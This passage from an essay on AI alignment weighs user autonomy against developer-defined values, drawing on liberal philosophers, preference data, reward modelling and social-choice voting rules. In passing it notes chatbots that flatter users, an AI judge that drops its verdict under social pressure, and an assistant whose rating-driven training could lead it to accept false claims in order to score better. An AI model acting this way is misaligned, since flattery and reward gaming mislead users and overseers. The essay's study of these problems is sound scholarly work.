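Local layers also require someone to decide which community's norms apply. The woman may live in one country, come from a family that left another, and belong to a congregation whose members disagree with both. Leibo and colleagues would give systems information about a user's region, social role and cultural practices. Region is the easiest of these to detect, but it may reveal little about a user's values. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60% of people in one and 40% in the other think a grown child should take in a frail parent. A single default for both countries would match the views of half of users. Separate defaults would raise this only to 60%, and the remaining 40% would get advice based on their neighbours' opinions.

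Consulting smaller groups does not remove the problem. Li describes a 2024 study that asked members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States which norms an AI system should follow, and found that their rules differed from the developers'. Asking such groups is better than guessing, but as Li points out, it burdens them with explaining their values, and the quality of the result may depend on whether a community has institutions that can organise a discussion. A group with respected representatives may get its norms recorded quickly. If those representatives are all men, the record may include the rule about daughters without any sign that the daughters disagree with it.

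An assistant can avoid some of these decisions by asking the user. It could ask the woman what her family expects and whether she agrees, without assigning her to a culture. Asking requires less personal information than inferring her background from her location and messages, which Leibo and colleagues admit raises privacy problems. It works less well when the assistant's answer affects people outside the conversation. The woman's mother may want to stay in her own home, and the assistant has heard only from the daughter.

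## Who decides what counts as a value, and do preferences protect people from that decision?

An assistant could ask the woman with the frail mother what she wants and leave the decision to her, instead of working out which community's norms apply to her. Liberals have long defended this approach. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never merely for her own good. Other people may reason or plead with her, but the decision is hers. Mill thought even an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider, who is likely to interfere in the wrong way and in the wrong place. He also thought people develop judgment by using it, so someone whose choices others always correct never learns to choose well.

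Mill did allow some corrections. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

### Why liberals trust people's own choices

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi adopts the principle of "preference autonomy", that a person's own preferences determine what is good for him. He contrasts it with the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that what matters is having mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi objects that people do not aim only at such states, that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they should, and that the criteria for recognising them are extremely unclear. Anyone who wants to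 separate real values from mere wants has to answer the same objections.

Harsanyi thinks that calling a person's want "bad for him" makes sense only if it conflicts with what he wants at some deeper level. He therefore counts only fully informed and carefully reasoned preferences, which he calls "true".

He also gives free choice a value of its own. Suppose one way of spending an evening would produce social utility W₁, and another would produce a smaller amount, W₂. Traditional utilitarianism permits only the better one. Harsanyi adds a positive "procedural utility" V for having a free choice, and permits the other one too if

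W₂ + V ≥ W₁.

If revising for an exam is worth 10 and reading a novel is worth 8, a student may read the novel as long as V is at least 2. An assistant that always steered him back to revision would gain 2 and lose V. Harsanyi doesn't say how to measure V, so we can't use the formula to decide how much steering is too much.

The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls defended neutrality, the principle that an institution should not favour one conception of the good life over another. In his essay "Liberalism" (1978), Dworkin argued that a government fails to treat citizens as equals if it prefers one conception because officials think it superior, or because more people hold it. His objection to favouring the more popular conception also counts against training an assistant on majority votes.

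de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, finds Harsanyi's principle disturbing as a standard for comparing how well people live. Rawls used a different standard. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compared people's shares of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. The state then has no need to judge the plans. Neither Rawls nor Dworkin thought that justice consists in satisfying preferences. Their arguments support leaving people free to pursue their own aims, which is different from adding those aims together.

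The economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the "inner rational agent", doesn't require people to have consistent preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he judges economic institutions by the opportunities they give people, whatever people do with those opportunities. IREF's *Sugden's response to behavioural paternalism* lists cooperation free from paternalism among the ideas captured by the book's title, which comes from Mill.

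In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this standard to choosing a pension at age 30. The saver doesn't know whether she will later want the money for a world cruise, dementia care or a bequest to a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser can still tell her that a larger pension is to her advantage without judging any of these uses.

Sugden also objects to treating a choice as mistaken on the grounds that the chooser lacks technical knowledge. For example, $100 that grows at 7% a year for ten years and $100 that becomes $197 after ten years are the same investment. Douglas Bernheim and other researchers ran an experiment using pairs of descriptions like these. They reasoned that if someone who misunderstands compound interest values the two differently, her answer to the version that states the payout is the correct one. Sugden compares the descriptions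 to two languages, neither more correct than the other, and calls the researchers' reasoning "rationalistic elitism". An AI assistant could avoid taking sides by telling the person that the investments are the same and asking whether she wants to change either answer.

In *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*, Godden expects many readers to object to the book's moral relativism. But Sugden's view that each person is the final authority on her own interests is itself a moral claim, and some traditions reject it.

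### From governments to AI developers

Dworkin and Rawls were writing about governments, which can force people to obey. A company that sells an assistant has no such power, and people don't generally expect a newspaper or a church to be neutral about the good life. The argument for holding AI developers to a stricter standard depends on how many people they influence. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, report in *Positive Alignment* that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. They want AI to actively support human flourishing, but they also object that a handful of scientists largely determine the values of the leading models.

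Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and its developer's theory of value is wrong about one in a thousand of them. Then 100,000 people get advice based on a mistake about what matters to them. Because each person gets the advice in private, they can't easily notice that others are getting the same bad advice. Readers who dislike a newspaper's view of the good life can at least see that other people are reading the same paper.

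Governments can also impose a theory of value through AI. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Chinese law requires generative AI systems to align with core socialist values, as the Communist Party defines them. Dworkin's objection applies directly to a law like this.

### Is acquiring wealth a value?

Edelman and colleagues describe a filter that excludes "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means to other ends. This exclusion often does the person no harm. If someone asked a nurse why she works extra shifts, she might say she sends the money to her family. An assistant that knew this could advise her better than one that knew only that she wanted money.

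Other people could reasonably object to treating wealth as only a means. A woman who runs a business may see making it grow as an achievement in its own right, and some religious believers regard prosperity as a blessing. Klingefjord and colleagues count a criterion as a value if the person who uses it considers it part of living well, so wealth could qualify for both. But a language model interviews them and decides what to write on the cards that record their values. If its instructions treated wealth as a standard example of a mere means, it might keep asking until they named something else.

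Rawls would object for a different reason. He agreed that wealth is a means, but included it among the primary goods because it is useful whatever a person's aims turn out to be. Sugden's pension example supports this. A 30-year-old saver can sensibly want more money before she knows what it is for, and an assistant that kept asking her for a deeper purpose would have misunderstood her.

The filter would matter even more if governments used it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that governments could tax "human-detached" economic activity, such as zero-sum financial speculation, at a higher rate, and use thick models to identify transactions that serve human interests. A trader could then complain that the state was taxing him because of somebody's theory of the good life. His complaint would be weaker if the government justified the tax by the losses speculation causes other people.

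### Are political slogans values?

Filtering out slogans such as "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values" requires a way to tell them apart from values. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another.

This definition of "ideological" is broad enough to include "abolish slavery" and "one person, one vote", since each is a demand for one social order over another. Klingefjord and colleagues consider it an advantage that people find it hard to claim values they have not used in their own choices, because this gives some protection against rousing speeches and social pressure. But the same difficulty could also exclude someone who cares deeply about how the state treats prisoners and has never had to make a choice that affected one.

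Defenders of the filter can answer that it affects only what an assistant uses to advise people. Someone whose slogan it rejects can still vote and campaign, and "Abolish the Police" gives an assistant little help in advising a user whose flat has been burgled. This answer is weaker when AI agents represent the public in negotiations over matters such as infrastructure, another use that Edelman and colleagues propose. People would expect such an agent to represent their political views as well as their personal ones.

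Dworkin would exclude some of the same statements from a count of preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, from external preferences, about what others should get. He thought counting both fails to treat people as equals. If a supporter of "Family Values" wants other couples to be unable to divorce, Dworkin would not count that preference. Harsanyi excludes malice for a similar reason. He bases our duties to others on goodwill, which could never oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of spite.

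Both exclusions are meant to be fair to the people whose preferences are excluded, and neither implies that they are wrong about what they value. The supporter of "Family Values" may dislike hearing that an assistant ignores his wishes about other people's marriages, but he has a better reason to be offended if a company tells him that what he cares about isn't really a value.

### Preference data also depend on someone's judgment

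People who avoid thick models still have to decide what to ask and whom. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, a small group of paid contractors makes the comparisons, following instructions from an even smaller group of employees. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that agreement with an average rater is not enough for alignment. Edelman and colleagues add that every method of collecting preferences includes assumptions about what is worth caring about, such as individual consumption or collective goods. They call the idea that preferences are theory-neutral a "fiction".

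Suppose a developer collects comparisons about career advice. In every pair, one reply recommends the better-paid job and the other recommends the more interesting one. If 70 of 100 raters choose the interesting job, the developer learns something about how people weigh pay against interest. But raters never had the option of a job closer to their grandparents, so the data don't measure how much that matters to them.

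Preference data are therefore not neutral, but their faults are in one respect easier to correct than those of a definition of values. A developer who has overlooked family can add replies that mention it, and one with too few religious raters can hire more, without first deciding how much family or religion should count. By contrast, adding participants does not correct a definition that excludes wealth.

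Anyone can read a definition of what counts as a value, so the business owner can find the sentence that excludes her goal and argue with it. With preference data, the rater who cares about living near her grandparents may never discover that nobody asked about it. Preference data protect people from the developer's explicit theory of value, but not from assumptions the developer never wrote down.

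### Do thick models limit only the form of values?

Edelman and colleagues compare thick models to a grammar because they think these models limit only the form of values. They also distinguish theories about the nature of value from theories of what is good, such as utilitarianism. One way to test whether thick models limit only form is to see what happens to people's convictions when they go through the process.

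Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Their paper compares familiar rules from each side of the debate with criteria drawn from the interviews.

| Familiar rule | Criterion from the interviews | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-choice" | Encourage her to make her own choice, without imposing any other agenda | Very little |
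| "Follow the word of the religious leader" | Help her find people with more wisdom and life experience | An authority becomes a source of advice |

The pro-choice view changes little, because it was already about letting her decide. The religious view loses the idea that the leader's word is binding, which a believer might think essential. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar change in participants who at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice with her faith and conscience.

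The format itself may not have caused the change, since a values card could list "what Scripture commands" as something a person attends to. The change may have come from the interviewer's questions, or from real reflection. About 89% of participants thought the final moral graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest, and a similar share felt well represented. But the other 11% of the 500 participants amounts to 55 people, and if most of them believed in religious authority, the process failed the group whose views it changed most.

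The claim that thick models limit only form is partly right. It holds for the requirement that every norm name a situation and an act, but requiring a value to be part of living well, or ranking it below a "wiser" one, affects content.

Mill proposed a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone with experience of both prefers. He never suggested that such a ranking would entitle anyone to overrule an adult's choice.

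### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

Almost any rule makes some ways of life easier than others. If an assistant tells everyone about their legal options, communities that rely on members not knowing those options will probably lose some members. Philosophers distinguish neutrality of effect from neutrality of justification. A policy is neutral in effect if it leaves all ways of life equally easy to pursue, which Rawls considered impracticable. It is neutral in justification if the reasons for it do not assume that some ways of life are better than others.

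A developer could defend the filter on slogans with a neutral reason. "Family Values" doesn't tell an assistant what to say to a particular person, and a conservative can accept that without giving up his beliefs. Whether the filter on wealth is neutral depends on the reason for it. If the developer thinks money has no place in a good life, the filter is not neutral. The developer could instead say that an assistant gives better advice when it knows what the money is for. That reason is neutral, but it only justifies asking what the money is for, not excluding the answer of someone who says she wants to be rich.

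### The case for judging values

The philosopher Joseph Raz rejected the idea that governments should be neutral about what makes a life good. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, and that it requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, so governments may support worthwhile activities. He thought there are many good ways to live, which no one person could combine, so he did not want everyone to live the same way. He also opposed coercing people out of bad choices that harm nobody, because coercion damages their autonomy.

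By Raz's argument, a developer could be right to build an assistant that encourages curiosity and discourages compulsive gambling. Laukkonen and colleagues want something similar, but with users and communities choosing which aims the system supports.

In "Liberal Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy" (2003), Richard Arneson attacked the usual arguments for government neutrality about what makes a life good. One is that reasonable people disagree about this. But they also disagree about justice, and few liberals conclude that governments should be neutral about justice. If some claims about the good life are as well supported as the claims about justice that governments already act on, it is hard to see why governments should ignore them.

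This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that nobody can know whether one life is better than another. Few people doubt that having friends is better than scrolling compulsively. But it is a weaker reply to Mill, whose case relies on how little outsiders know about a person's circumstances and on what she loses when they decide for her. His case seems especially strong against AI developers, who know users mainly through their messages, profit when they keep using the product and cannot be voted out. A developer may be right that studying is generally better than playing games, but not know that tonight's game is the only thing a student does with his sister.

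### How developers treat autonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to combine respect for users' choices with some concern for their welfare. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to consider their long-term flourishing as well as what they want at the moment. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

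This is close to Harsanyi's idea of true preferences, except that the model has to guess what the person would think on reflection. If a student asks for solutions to a practice sheet, a model that has learned to value learning may guess that he would really rather be taught, whereas Mill would want it to ask him.

OpenAI's Model Spec aims to give users as much autonomy and ability to customise the assistant as is safe and feasible. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a December 2025 update added directives to "love humanity, be curious, be warm". These directives favour one kind of character, but a user who finds warmth irritating can ask for curt answers, so the directives restrict him less than a rule he could not change.

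### Consent, contestability and exit

Defenders of preferences and of thick models could agree on some safeguards, such as consent. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals.

Consent becomes complicated when people change their minds. Suppose the student tells his assistant in September not to give him solutions to practice sheets, then asks for them in December. The assistant could remind him of the earlier instruction and let him cancel it, perhaps after a day's delay that he agreed to at the start. Harsanyi could accept this if it gave the student time to think. Someone who follows Sugden would insist that cancelling remain easy, because the instruction reduces the student's opportunities.

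Another safeguard is to let people see and challenge the developer's decisions. Laukkonen and colleagues compare public model specifications to the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet, some of which have public comment periods and visible changes. After surveying people in 19 countries, OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec that respondents disagreed with. It rejected some proposals, including customised political content and erotica, because of the risks. Publishing a refusal lets critics challenge it, although the company still makes the final decision.

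Developers of thick models could do the same with their filters by letting each participant correct her own values card and publishing a list of what the filter removed and how often. If 40 of 500 people said that getting rich was part of their idea of a good life but none of their cards mentioned it, readers of the list could ask why.

Laukkonen and colleagues also want groups to be free to "fork and exit", meaning to adapt a system or abandon it for another. They imagine a market in which parents could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity and add it to a general model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose having many AI systems with different standards instead of one that serves everybody.

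Being able to leave protects only the people who choose. A child has to live with the homeschooling package a parent picks, and a student who switches to an assistant that will write his graded exam affects classmates who never agreed to the switch.

Some users may also find it hard to leave even when nothing formally stops them. *Taking psychology seriously* uses self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, to argue that Sugden's opportunity criterion is a step in the right direction but insufficient. Someone who has spent a year confiding in one assistant has the same alternatives as a new user but would lose much more by switching. Developers could reduce that loss by letting people transfer their conversations, settings and values cards to another company's system.

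## When are preferences enough, and how can they be combined with richer inputs?

Most objections to preference data matter little when someone asks an assistant to book a flight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward function can work in narrow settings where people willingly trade their values off against one another. Their examples are buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost, time against comfort, or correctness against length. The choice should involve no sharp practical or moral dilemma, and the system should be a limited tool, so that a badly learned reward does little harm outside the task. They think a single score per outcome is inadequate for an assistant that helps someone with many things over a long period, because that person's preferences change, conflict across contexts and sometimes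 don't settle which option is better.

### Three test cases

Suppose a traveller can pay $400 for an 11-hour journey or $540 for a 7-hour one. She has to decide whether saving four hours is worth $140, or $35 an hour. Her earlier bookings may show roughly how much she will pay to save an hour, and an assistant that knows this can rank flights it has never seen. If it gets the rate wrong, she loses some money or a few hours.

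Even here, a rate learned from her holidays would be wrong for a trip to see her dying father. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward for each value and changing their weights with the context, perhaps by letting the user switch modes. That would work for flights, since "holiday" and "emergency" are easy to tell apart.

The student's request for exam solutions resembles the maths homework case, one of their own examples. If he is practising, he can decide for himself whether he wants a short answer or a full explanation. If the exam counts, a rule forbids the help and part of the harm falls on other students, and his preferences may not reflect that harm. So the assistant can't tell from the subject of a request alone whether preferences are enough. It also has to know who else the answer affects and which rules apply.

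Suppose a woman asks whether she should leave her husband. She may have no set rate for trading companionship for independence, and her values may change with her decision. She may care more about independence after a year alone, or more about the marriage after a year of counselling. Either choice could then satisfy the preferences it produced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that asking what a person would want with more information helps when she is still learning what she wants, but not when her values themselves change. Her rating of the conversation would also be poor evidence of whether the advice was good, since people in the experiments on flattery gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side. The assistant could still rely on her preferences for parts of the problem, such as finding a lawyer she can afford.

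A general assistant may receive all three requests, so it has to detect when a task stops being narrow. One sign is that people hesitate over the trade-off. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) cites research on kidney allocation in which people could become indecisive when their answers had moral implications. A developer could ask people to state the trade-off directly. If many refuse, or give very different answers each time, any single exchange rate in the model comes from the developer's method rather than from the people asked.

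### Comparisons with the rater's reasons

When preferences are not enough, developers can add other information, most simply by asking raters to explain their choices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building reward models, reports that even trained annotators could not confidently choose between the answers in some pairs. It also criticises preference data for leaving out how the two answers differ.

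Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons for a simulated robot that drives to a goal around obstacles. A person watched two clips of the robot on the same course, chose the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers trained a small network to predict both the choices and the ticks by minimising

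errors on choices + 0.2 × errors on reasons + 0.001 × smoothing penalty.

The smoothing penalty discourages large rewards and sudden jumps in reward, and uses no human input. The robot was then trained on its ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Reward model trained on | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
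|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Three annotators also compared routes without knowing which version had produced them. At a weight of 0.1, adding reasons raised their preference for a version's routes from 33.1% with choices alone to 65.4%, but smoothing alone, a penalty that contains no information about anyone's reasons, raised it to 68.3%. The study used only 350 comparisons, and some of the differences in the table are within the variation between runs.

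In this design, the choices and ticks are evidence, and the target is still what the rater prefers, because the robot never uses the predicted reasons directly. But the ticks may help only by making a model trained on few examples more stable. Researchers could test this by shuffling the ticks between comparisons and training again. If the shuffled ticks work as well as the real ones, the content of the reasons adds nothing. Researchers could also swap some clips after the rater chooses, as Wu did with AI replies, to see whether raters tick reasons for a route they rejected.

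Developers can also have a model write the reasons for preferences after they are collected. *RationalRewards* (2026) did this for 80,000 existing image comparisons, and about 72% of the explanations passed a check for consistency with the recorded preferences. The paper reports using 10 to 20 times less data than usual and credits this to what the explaining model already knew. The explanations are therefore the model's guesses about the raters, and the check cannot show whether raters would recognise them as their own reasons.

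### Inferred criteria that a person can correct

A user can check such guesses if the system shows them to her. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) describes an early system of this kind for choosing cars. The user picks between pairs of cars, and the program infers which features matter most to her and lists them in order. She can then say, for example, that price should rank above seating capacity, and the program revises its model.

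The same method would work for booking flights. Suppose the traveller's last five bookings all left early in the morning, and the system infers that she likes early departures. She replies that she chose them because they were cheap. If the early flight was always the cheapest, the system could not have told from her bookings alone which explanation was right, but it can from her reply.

Developers can use a person's choices and corrections to learn either what she will choose in future, which Wojtowicz and colleagues try to predict, or which criteria she endorses. The two differ when someone says that health matters most to her but keeps ordering takeaways. A developer who wants to predict her choices will treat her statement as the mistake, while one who wants to serve her criteria will treat the takeaways as lapses, and more data won't settle which aim to choose.

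Methods that infer rules from a whole dataset, like the one by Findeis and colleagues, could also improve if developers asked the raters whether they endorse the rules. If raters chose answers with numbered lists but said that lists shouldn't count in an answer's favor, developers would have a reason not to train on that pattern.

People may approve any flattering description of themselves. Researchers could test this by reversing one criterion in some people's summaries. If most people accept the reversed version, approval of the unaltered summaries is weak evidence that they are accurate.

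### Better ways of combining people's rankings

The two designs discussed so far improve what a developer learns from each person. Conitzer and colleagues focus on how to combine many people's feedback. They argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions, when choosing who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it.

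In one of their proposals, several people rank the same set of answers, the developer explicitly chooses a voting rule to combine the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. The choice of rule can matter a great deal. They give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
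| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Borda count, which ordinary reward models approximate, gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, X over Y, and Y wins.

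Developers who want to use such rules need several people's judgments of the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset that includes 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people. Two-thirds of the dataset's comparisons are in languages other than English. The answers were deliberately varied because models' default answers were too similar to show how people's preferences differ.

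*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work on problems with the usual method, including that near-copies of an answer can change the result. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters prefer the exam solutions (A) to an explanation of the method (B). The developer adds a clumsy paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 70% because it always beats its copy, so the assistant learns to explain the method. Adding refusals to the data produced the same percentages earlier, but that change showed that nobody ranked B last, while the paraphrase adds no information about what people want. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though somebody has to decide how to measure resemblance.

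Asking each person more than one question can also distinguish indifferent raters from two strongly opposed camps. One comparison per person isn't enough, but Halpern and colleagues report that two are, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Roughly, indifferent people answer similar questions inconsistently, while committed people don't.

Social choice therefore answers the complaint that reward models hide disagreement and settle it by a rule nobody chose. A developer could also pick a rule that protects minorities. But social choice doesn't supply missing reasons, show whether someone ranked answers by taste or by a norm, or decide whether a malicious ranking should count. In social choice, rankings are usually evidence of a collective preference, but they can instead be evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is accurate. Conitzer and colleagues cite research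 suggesting that votes by diverse groups help with such questions.

The remaining weakness is that training may not preserve the results of a good voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a fixed set of features can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. A developer could check for this by testing the trained assistant on prompts where all the annotators agreed.

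### Votes on principles

People can also vote on what an assistant should do in general, as members of the public did for the experimental constitution described earlier. The votes are evidence of what people will accept. The developer compiles them into a text, and the assistant is aligned to that text.

Conitzer and colleagues mention that combining people's judgments can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. For example, when three people vote on two principles and on a particular case, each principle can win a majority even though a majority also rejects what the two principles together imply for the case.

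| Voter | The assistant may help with anything that harms nobody else | Writing a student's graded exam harms nobody else | The assistant may write the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but an assistant that follows the two winning principles will write the exam, which two of the three voters oppose. A second vote, in which the same people judge the answers that the principles produce, would reveal this weakness. Voting only on principles, or only on answers, would not reveal it.

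Conitzer and colleagues suggest an intermediate design that could use both preferences and judgments about principles. People would rank answers and justify the ranking by saying how well each answer satisfies a fixed list of principles, such as honesty and learning. The system would learn to score answers on each principle separately, and then learn how to combine the scores. Critics could inspect the weight given to each principle. However, Conitzer and colleagues propose this design without testing it, and a fixed list leaves out principles its designers didn't think of.

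### Preferences inside limits set by norms

The last design applies norms first and preferences second. The developer decides which norms fit the assistant's role, for instance through the agreements that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. For each request, the assistant works out which norms apply, discards the replies that would violate them, and chooses among the rest according to what the user wants. If a student asks for help with a graded exam, it discards replies that give the solutions, then chooses between a short hint and a long explanation based on the student's preferences.

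A user's requests are evidence of what would help them, and the AI's target is the standard of a good assistant, which includes serving the user's wishes within limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this arrangement but do not test it experimentally.

How much the norms limit the assistant's reply depends on the request. For the flight, they exclude almost nothing, so the traveller's preferences determine the result. For the marriage, they forbid deceiving the woman or pressing her to stay with a violent husband, but in most cases several acceptable replies remain, and she may have no settled preference among them. The assistant would then inform her and let her choose. Another norm might limit how closely its advice follows her existing opinions, since Halpern and colleagues cite concerns that personalised systems can reinforce such opinions.

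This design depends on keeping the user's wishes out of the decision about which norms apply. A student who wants the solutions may say that the exam is only for practice, and an assistant trained partly on his ratings would score better by accepting this claim. Researchers could give an assistant the same facts about an exam many times and vary only how insistently the student asks. If it classifies the exam as practice more often when he insists, his preferences are setting the limits that were supposed to constrain them. This is a real risk because the typical AI judge in Wu's tests abandoned its verdict under explicit social pressure.
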